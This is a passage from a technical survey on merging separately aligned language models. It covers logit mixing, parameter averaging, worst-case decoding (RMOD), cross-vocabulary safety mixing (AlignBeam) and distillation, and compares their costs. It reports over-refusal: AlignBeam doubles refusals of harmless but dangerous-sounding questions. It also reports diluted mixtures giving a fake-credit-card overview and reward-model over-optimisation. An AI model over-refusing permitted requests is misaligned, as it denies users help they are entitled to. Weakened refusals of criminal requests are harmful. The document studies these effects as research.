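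If the penalties are known, the bias can be corrected by setting each w_i in proportion to c_i β_i, where c_i is the intended coefficient on reward i. In the example, equal coefficients require weights of 0.33 for the helpful policy and 0.67 for the harmless one. The resulting penalty is 0.075, the average of the two policies' penalties. Parameter averaging has the same bias to the extent that the averaged network's logits match the mixed ones.

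### Reward scales and unfinished training

Multiplying a reward by 10 has the same effect on its policy as dividing the penalty by 10, so an arbitrary choice of units can change the balance as much as a deliberate choice of coefficients. *Two is better than one* (2026) gives an example from retraining, in which one reward lies between 0 and 1 and the range of the other depends on vocabulary size. When the researchers simply added the two rewards, the second's effect on training was roughly ten times as large as the first's.

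Most remedies put the rewards on a common scale before training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) rescales every reward using statistics from responses sampled from the reference model, and keeps that scale fixed. *ORPG* (2026) also takes fixed statistics from a separate set of prompts. Another option is to rescale each reward by its minimum and maximum, which requires knowing its range in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) avoids that requirement by scoring each response against others in the same batch, and gets similar Pareto fronts.

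Putting rewards on a common scale makes their coefficients easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how much each objective matters. If responses hardly differ in spelling, dividing the spelling reward by its standard deviation turns small differences in that reward into large ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt, so the effective coefficient on a reward can change from prompt to prompt.

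Stopping training early lowers a reward's weight, the opposite of a weak penalty's effect. If a policy has moved only halfway from the reference model to its optimum, measured in log-probabilities, its reward counts half as much as intended. Combining policies that stopped at different stages therefore distorts the balance between their rewards. Real training doesn't move every log-probability by the same fraction, so no single correction is exact.

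A developer who still has the reward models can estimate the effective penalties by plotting log(π_i/π_ref) against r_i for several responses to each prompt and fitting a line. The slope estimates 1/β_i, including the effects of the reward's scale and any early stopping. For example, a slope of 8 for a policy trained at β = 0.1 would mean an effective penalty of 0.125. If the points lie far from the line, the policy has learned something other than the reward, and rescaling its coefficient will not fix that.

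The alternative is to try several coefficients on validation prompts and choose by the results. This also catches effects that the formula misses, such as the look-ahead factor. The tests need to cover the range of interest, because equal changes in a coefficient can produce unequal changes in behaviour. When Shi and colleagues lowered the harmlessness coefficient from 0 to −4 in steps of 1, raising the helpfulness coefficient to match, the harmlessness score fell by 3.7, then 1.5, 0.3 and 1.1. The helpfulness score rose from 7.28 to 8.68, then fell to 7.49.

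Coefficients chosen using validation prompts can fail when users' prompts differ from those prompts, as *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* points out.

### Dilution

Even with equal penalties and scales, combining many policies weakens the effect of each one. With M policies and coefficients of 1/M, the exponent in the pooled policy contains r_i/(Mβ), so each reward acts as if its penalty were M times as strong. Suppose β is 0.1 and response A scores 0.2 higher than response B on one objective. The policy trained on that objective alone multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.4. In an equal mixture of five policies, if the other four rewards score A and B equally, the factor is only 1.5. If all five rewards scored A higher by 0.2, the factor would be 7.4 again, so the mixture weakens only the preferences that the policies don't share.

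An example from Liu and colleagues suggests how this could affect safety. They asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card, and the aligned model advised strongly against it. With a coefficient of 1/6 on the aligned model and 5/6 on the reference model, the response opened with a disclaimer about not condoning crime, then gave a general overview of the method. An equal mixture of six policies would produce the same distribution if one had learned to refuse this request and the other five still matched the reference model.

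This result is correct for a weighted reward with coefficients of 1/6. A user who expects each quality at full strength wants the sum of the rewards instead, which requires setting every coefficient to 1 and giving the reference model an exponent of 1 − M.

As in decoding-time realignment, a negative exponent on the reference model magnifies training errors. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical token a probability of one in a million and each of three policies gives it one in 100,000. Combining the policies with coefficients of 1 raises the token's probability to about one in 1,000, and a 500-token response would have a 39% chance of containing such a token. In the credit card example, a coefficient of 10 on the aligned model still produced a refusal, but with words run together.

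Coefficients that add up to a total T between 1 and M are a compromise. If they are equal, each reward acts as if its penalty were M/T times as strong. A developer can raise T until validation responses start to deteriorate.

### When one policy can veto a response

A policy can nearly rule out a response by giving it a very low probability, but the strength of this effect depends on the policy's coefficient. If a policy makes a token 10,000 times less likely than the reference model does, a coefficient of 0.5 divides the token's score by 100, but a coefficient of 0.1 divides it by only 2.5. Dilution therefore also weakens a policy's ability to rule out responses. This changes if the program discards each model's unlikely tokens before mixing. Discarding a token sets its probability to zero, which stays zero when raised to any positive power, so any policy with a positive coefficient can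 block a token completely.

A veto is useful when each policy can detect a fault that the others miss. If one policy has learned not to reveal private information, the low probability it gives to a response that does so should count, even when the response is helpful, polite and brief. But a low probability can also mean that a policy is unfamiliar with a kind of text. This may partly explain why a nearly equal mixture of three Tülu models did much worse at coding than the coding specialist. The general models may have given low probabilities to correct but unusual code.

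Logit mixing can also apply a veto too late, because it ignores disagreements that appear only after the opening words.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

A weighted sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a gain in helpfulness can then offset a violation of safety, privacy or legal requirements that should be non-negotiable. It recommends rules that put these requirements before any other objective.

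Suppose the question about cleaners has a third possible response, a brief warning not to mix bleach with other products.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted reward, equal coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Brief warning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The warning is the only response with a positive score on both objectives, yet no coefficients give it the highest weighted reward. The full answer scores highest when the coefficient on helpfulness is above 0.5, and the refusal scores highest when it is below. At exactly 0.5, these two very different responses tie, a problem that *ParetoHqD* (2025) also describes.

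*ParetoHqD* and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argue more generally that fixed coefficients cannot reach every part of a Pareto front that bends inward. This is true of single responses, as in the table, and of policies that one network can represent, but not of average scores over all possible policies. For example, a policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses half the time averages 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, which is at least as good as the warning on both. Coefficients can therefore enforce a minimum average level of harmlessness, if someone finds the right values, but they cannot guarantee that each response meets that minimum, which is usually what a safety standard requires.

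Retraining on a weighted sum of rewards has similar problems. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With the coefficient on correctness kept at 1, lowering the one on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of responses over the limit on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. According to the researchers, the model keeps its answers short even for a small reward because this is much easier to learn than solving the problems.

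They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With their own training method, which normalises each reward separately, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The coefficient also controlled length more reliably, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses. *ORPG* similarly compares lengths only among correct answers.

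Mixing policies after training cannot add this kind of condition. Combining a policy trained for correctness with one trained for brevity gives an optimum for a weighted sum of their rewards, and no choice of coefficients can limit the brevity reward to correct answers. But a developer can train one specialist on the conditional reward and then mix it with others as usual.

The right balance can also differ between prompts. A question about medication may call for more caution than a request for a poem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that a policy trained on one set of coefficients with a weak penalty does worse than the best possible policy under another set that favours different responses. Mixing has an advantage over retraining here because the coefficients can change with every prompt, although choosing them is difficult.

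### Protecting the worst-off objective

One way to choose coefficients without asking the user is to maximise the score of the worst-performing objective. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) prove in *MPO* that the solution to one version of this problem is a pooled policy, so only the coefficients need to be found.

They first replace each reward r_i with β log(π_i/π_ref), which differs from r_i by a constant for each prompt. Without this kind of adjustment, a reward that is always lower than the others would always count as the worst, and the rest would have no influence. After the replacement, the average reward minus the KL penalty equals −β KL(π‖π_i), so maximising the worst objective means minimising the policy's largest divergence from any specialist. The worst objective is the one whose specialist the mixture resembles least, which is not necessarily the one with the lowest original reward.

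Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B policies for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare the responses with the reference model's. For policies trained at β = 0.5, the lowest of the three win rates was 53.1% for their method, 50.0% for an equal average of the parameters and 46.1% for retraining on the worst-case objective. At β = 0.1, the lowest win rates were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6%, and every method lost to the reference model on helpfulness. Their method differs from averaging in both the coefficients and the way it combines the policies, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficients.

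Their method uses the same coefficients for every prompt. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), the method proposed in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, chooses new ones several times within a response. It uses a reference model and one value function per objective instead of separately aligned policies:

1. The reference model writes several candidate continuations, typically 16 candidates of 16 tokens each.
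2. The value functions predict the final reward on each objective if the response continues from each candidate.
3. Starting from equal coefficients, the program adjusts them to minimise the average of exp((w₁V₁ + … + w_nV_n)/β) over the candidates, where V_i is the predicted reward on objective i.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value and repeats the process from there.

The third step shifts the coefficients toward objectives with low expected values. At the exact solution, all objectives with a positive coefficient have the same expected value, and any objective with a coefficient of zero has an expected value at least as high.

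Suppose three equally likely candidates have predicted helpfulness and harmlessness of (2, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 1.2). With equal coefficients, the first would score highest, at 1. With β = 0.2, step 3 gives coefficients of 0.34 and 0.66, and the candidates score 0.69, 0.90 and 0.79, so RMOD keeps the balanced one. But if the balanced candidate had scored 0.7 on both objectives, RMOD would have chosen the third, which has no predicted helpfulness. The theory's guarantee of equal averages on the two objectives applies to a policy that picks candidates at random with suitable probabilities, and it is lost when RMOD always keeps the top candidate.

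The researchers report that a strong penalty keeps the coefficients nearly equal, while a weak one concentrates weight on the worst objective. In the exact solution, however, a very strong penalty puts all the weight on whichever objective is worst under the reference model, because the policy can hardly move away from that model. The reported coefficients probably stay nearly equal because the program starts them equal and takes a limited number of steps, which shrink as the penalty grows.

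### Results on two to ten objectives

The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o also scored each response on both objectives, and a method won on a prompt if the lower of its two scores was higher than the reference model's lower score.

| Method | Worst-case reward | KL divergence from the reference model | Win rate, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
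| RMOD | 1.27 | at most 27.7 | 59.1 |
| Same decoding, equal coefficients | 1.12 | at most 28.1 | 57.6 |
| Model trained on RMOD's responses | 1.00 | 8.5 | 57.9 |
| Retraining with GRPO, equal coefficients | 0.78 | 336 | 54.6 |
| Retraining with DPO, equal coefficients | 0.39 | 0.6 | 52.8 |

RMOD did clearly better than equal coefficients on the rewards it was optimising, at a similar limit on divergence. Their win rates as judged by GPT-4o differed by 1.5 points, less than the margin of error of about 3 points on each rate with 1,024 prompts. Logit mixing and parameter averaging had lower worst-case rewards than decoding with equal coefficients. However, both used policies trained with GRPO, and the very large divergence of the retrained GRPO policy suggests that those specialists may also have drifted far from the reference model.

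In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for the ugliest part of the model's body. The response with equal coefficients scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness, while RMOD's scored 1.41 and 1.15. RMOD's response was more balanced and also had the higher equally weighted reward, 1.28 compared with 0.77. Decoding with equal coefficients therefore didn't maximize the reward it was meant to maximize, probably because the search considers few candidates and the value functions make mistakes.

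With five objectives from the UltraFeedback dataset, decoding with equal coefficients improved the other objectives but lowered safety, while RMOD raised safety with little loss on the others. In the largest test, models wrote one-sentence comments on everyday situations, which were scored on up to ten values, including autonomy, justice and compassion. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal coefficients throughout. Both methods did worse as more values were added, whether in the original order or in reverse.

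Worst-case protection also requires reward levels to be comparable across objectives, which a weighted sum does not. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks responses, but it can make harmlessness the lowest-scoring objective on every prompt. The researchers normalised the five UltraFeedback rewards for this reason, but an average score on one objective may not be as acceptable as an average score on another.

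### Errors in the rewards

No choice of coefficients can correct a reward model that measures the wrong thing. If reward i contains an error e_i, the pooled policy's exponent contains w_i e_i/β_i. Lowering w_i shrinks this term, but reduces the influence of the objective by the same proportion.

Combining policies helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three policies are trained on reward models that each overrate long answers by 0.1. With coefficients of 1/3, the mixture keeps the full bias of 0.1, while each policy's distinctive contribution falls to a third. Raising all the coefficients to 1 restores those contributions but triples the bias to 0.3.

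The tests of RMOD include a clear case of a faulty reward. The researchers generated several complete responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and had GPT-4o judge it by its lower score on the two objectives. Selecting for harmlessness won 52.7% of comparisons with 4 responses per prompt, but only 51.1% with 16. Selecting by the lower of the two rewards, which should have suited this test best, fell from 54.2% with 8 responses to 52.6% with 16. The researchers attribute both declines to over-optimising the harmlessness reward model, a small model based on GPT-2. Selecting for helpfulness alone won 58.5% with 16 responses, close to RMOD's 59.1%. A rule that maximises the lowest reward depends most on that reward, so it is especially vulnerable when that reward is wrong.

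## What does each method cost, and what can it be used with?

Logit mixing and parameter averaging both need one training run per objective. After training, logit mixing runs every model for every token, while parameter averaging takes extra work only when the coefficients change. The table compares both methods with retraining, for n objectives and m sets of coefficients.

| | Retraining | Logit mixing | Parameter averaging |
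|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | m | n | n |
| Models in memory for one setting | 1 | n, or one base model with n adapters | 1 |
| Forward passes per token | 1 | n | 1 |
| A new set of coefficients requires | A training run | Changing n numbers | Computing a new average |
| A new objective requires | Retraining for every setting that includes it | One training run, then one more pass per token | One training run |
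| The policies must share | Nothing | A vocabulary | An architecture and a starting network |
| The developer needs | Reward models or preference data | Every model's logits | Every model's parameters |

If the coefficients don't add up to 1, logit mixing also has to run the reference model, which makes n + 1 passes.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer wants to offer eleven balances of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, each giving weight to at least two of these objectives, with a model that has 7 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, one copy of the model takes about 14 GB.

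| | Retraining | Logit mixing | Parameter averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Forward passes per token | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Memory for one setting, full models | 14 GB | 42 GB | 14 GB |
| Memory for all eleven settings, full models | 154 GB | 42 GB | 154 GB |
| Memory for all eleven settings, adapters | About 14 GB | About 14 GB | About 14 GB |

Adapters remove most of the differences in memory use between the methods. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained rank-8 adapters for the query, key and value matrices of Alpaca-7B. Each adapter has about 6.3 million parameters and takes up 13 MB, so eleven of them add only 1% to the size of the base model. Shi and colleagues also suggest reducing the memory that logit mixing needs by using adapters or spreading the models over several machines.

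Adapters don't reduce the memory needed to keep track of the text. While generating, a model caches intermediate results for all earlier tokens, and each policy needs its own cache because its adapter changes those results. For LLaMA-2-7B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or 2.1 GB for a 4,000-token conversation. Twenty such conversations at once need 42 GB with an averaged model and 126 GB with three mixed policies. Newer designs need less (about a ninth as much for Qwen2.5-7B), but mixing the logits of three policies still triples the amount.

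### Measured speed

*Swiss-Knife* reports 8.08 tokens per second for logit mixing with three adapters on one Qwen2.5-7B model, and 24.5 for the base model alone. The base model was 3.03 times as fast, almost exactly the difference expected from running three passes in a row for each token. Switching adapters took 0.05 milliseconds, while the base model took about 41 milliseconds to produce a token, so nearly all the extra time goes to the passes.

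The three passes for each token can run in parallel. A GPU that serves only a few requests spends much of its time reading parameters from memory, and passes that share a base model can share that reading, so generation should slow by less than a factor of three. The advantage shrinks on a busy server, where other users' requests already fill the GPU. Such a server can handle roughly a third as many users when each token takes three passes.

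### Serving many users

Logit mixing applies the coefficients after the models compute their logits. The same loaded models can therefore process requests with different coefficients in one batch, and a user can change the balance partway through a conversation.

Averaging full models is less convenient because each setting of the coefficients produces a different network. The server has to store a 14 GB copy for each setting or compute a new average when a request arrives, and requests with different settings cannot share a batch. Storing merged models for a thousand users with different coefficients would take 14 TB. Jang and colleagues propose averaging on the fly, which saves storage but requires keeping the separate policies available. A service could also round each user's coefficients to the nearest of a few standard settings.

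With adapters, most of this inconvenience disappears. Suppose W is one of the base model's matrices, x is its input, and B_i and A_i are the two factors of adapter i. The server can compute

Wx + w₁B₁(A₁x) + w₂B₂(A₂x) + w₃B₃(A₃x)

with each request's own coefficients. This gives exactly the same result as averaging the full networks, in a single pass. Three rank-8 adapters add only about 0.3% to the arithmetic, although small matrix operations are inefficient and the real slowdown would be larger. A developer who trained every policy as an adapter on one base model therefore doesn't need logit mixing to serve many different users. The reason to choose it would be the quality of the results, or models that cannot be averaged.

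### Small specialists for a large model

Training three specialists itself takes a lot of computing resources when the model is large. A model with 65 billion parameters takes up 130 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, and Lin and colleagues did not test parameter averaging at that size because it would have required training two such models.

Logit mixing takes less training compute if we train only small specialists and use them to steer a large model that stays unchanged. The log-ratio log(π_i/π_ref) equals the reward divided by β, up to a constant, so a small policy and its small reference model together provide an estimate of the reward. Adding the difference between their logits to the large model's logits approximates the large model's optimum for that reward. Shi and colleagues show that their theory covers proxy tuning, an existing method of this kind, under certain assumptions.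 The method mainly requires the difference between the small models' logits to reflect the reward accurately, even for text that only the large model would write.

Lin and colleagues timed this approach with three 1.1-billion-parameter specialists and a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Generating 512 tokens on an A40 GPU took 59 seconds. Their own method, PARM, took 39 seconds because it replaces the three specialists with one small model that takes the coefficients as input. Its adapter has the form BWA instead of BA, where W is a small matrix computed partly from the coefficients. They draw new coefficients at random for each training step, so the model learns the whole range of coefficients in one run.

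PARM also gave better trade-offs. When the specialists and the base model each had 7 billion parameters, the area under the front between helpfulness and harmlessness was 113 for PARM, 90 for logit mixing and 70 for parameter averaging (larger is better). But to add an objective, the developer has to retrain the single conditioned model on all the objectives, whereas the other two methods need only one new specialist.

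### What the models must have in common

Parameter averaging has stricter requirements than logit mixing. Two networks with different numbers of layers have no matching parameters to average, and networks with the same design but different starting points usually perform badly when averaged. The developer also needs access to the parameters, which rules out models that a company offers only as an online service.

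Logit mixing works with models that differ in size, design and training history, as long as they use the same vocabulary. Each model can also run on its own version of the prompt, with different instructions. But the software needs logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, which a service that returns only finished text doesn't provide.

The need for a shared vocabulary restricts which models can be combined, because model families divide text into tokens differently. One family may have a single token for "unfortunately" where another uses two or three, and token number 500 can stand for an unrelated piece of text in each. Mixing byte by byte avoids the problem, but it took more than a minute per response in the tests described earlier.

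### AlignBeam: mixing across vocabularies

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed a faster method, AlignBeam, for a specific problem. Fine-tuning a model for medicine or finance often weakens its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the best available safe model may come from another family. AlignBeam mixes the two models' predictions for only the first few tokens, on the theory that the opening largely decides whether a response is a refusal:

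1. The program takes the safe model's 50 most likely next tokens, turns each into text, and splits that text again using the specialist's vocabulary.
2. If the result is a single token, its score is α times the safe model's probability plus 1 − α times the specialist's. By default, α is 0.5. The program drops tokens that split into several pieces, which happens to about 12% of them when the models come from different families.
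3. The three tokens with the highest scores each start a candidate response. The program extends each candidate with mixed predictions until it has six tokens (20 for one mathematics model).
4. The specialist finishes all three candidates alone, and a small judge model picks the safest.

Chawla and colleagues call this logit mixing, but step 2 averages probabilities, which can select a different token than mixing logits would. Suppose the safe model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.01, while the specialist gives them 0.02 and 0.7. With equal coefficients, the averages are 0.31 and 0.355, so "Sure" comes first. Logit mixing uses geometric means, which are 0.11 and 0.08, so "Sorry" would come first. However, any token outside the safe model's top 50 gets no score, so it can't be chosen, whatever probability the specialist gives it. The translation between vocabularies would also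 work with geometric means.

The tests used one safe model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with five others of 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them from different families. The table shows average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Original models (%) | With AlignBeam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 38.1 | 91.5 |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 25.9 | 76.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 19.5 | 21.0 |

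WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised in longer, misleading prompts, and AlignBeam barely helped on it. Chawla and colleagues attribute this partly to harmful content that appears after the mixed opening. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses politely worded refusals, but the improvement was also small when a judge model scored the responses.

The alignment of the safe model explains only part of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 17.5% to 94.4% with the aligned Qwen model, but also to 69.4% with a version of Qwen that had no alignment training. The method also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 11.0% to 22.3%. Accuracy in mathematics and medicine fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but those tests used a single candidate and a more permissive prompt for the safe model, so they don't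 measure the loss of accuracy under the settings that produced the refusals.

With three candidates, responses took about 5 to 6.6 times as long as with the specialist alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. Finishing the candidates took about 69% of that time, so translating between vocabularies is not the main cause of the slowdown. With one candidate and no judge, responses took about twice as long and kept roughly 80% of the safety gain.

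Mixing logits only at the start of the response suits refusals, but it would work less well for objectives such as brevity or humour, which depend on choices throughout the response. Those objectives would require translating between the vocabularies at every token. The dropped tokens would then matter more, because the mixture could never use a word that the other vocabulary splits into several tokens.

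### Distilling a mixture into one model

A third option is to distill the logit mixture into a single student model. The mixture generates responses, and the student learns to match its next-token probabilities. The student then runs at normal speed with one copy in memory. Distillation, like retraining, sets the balance during training, so a developer would first use mixing to choose the coefficients, as with decoding-time realignment.

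For the eleven balances in the worked case, distillation would take three training runs for the specialists and eleven for the students, which is more than retraining. It makes sense when many people will use one setting. Training the student on a token takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and running the three teachers adds three more. Serving the student instead of all three specialists then saves two passes per token. By this rough estimate, distillation makes up for its added computation once the student has served about three times as many tokens as it trained on. With 100 million training tokens, that is 300 million served tokens, or 600,000 responses of 500 tokens.

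Distillation could also make the slow corrections for the look-ahead factor practical. If the training responses come from rejection sampling or sequential Monte Carlo, the student learns to imitate the pooled policy instead of the token-by-token approximation, and the developer has to do the extra sampling only once. But the student may not match its teacher, as happened with the model trained on RMOD's responses.

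The teachers and the student can have different architectures and vocabularies. In *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) match the models' predictions in two stages. They first pair up positions in the two tokenized versions of a text. At each pair, they then take each model's ten most likely tokens and move the probability from one list to the other. They choose the moves that minimize the number of characters that must change to turn one token into the other, weighted by the probability moved. The student trains on a blend of the matched predictions and the ordinary next-token objective.

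This matching is softer than AlignBeam's, since a token without an exact counterpart can pass its probability to tokens with similar spelling. But tokens with similar spelling can have different meanings. "Safe" and "unsafe" differ by only two letters, and matching them could be a serious error when the purpose is alignment. Zeng and colleagues report improvements in several general abilities, but they aimed to build a stronger model and did not test whether a student preserves a chosen balance between objectives.
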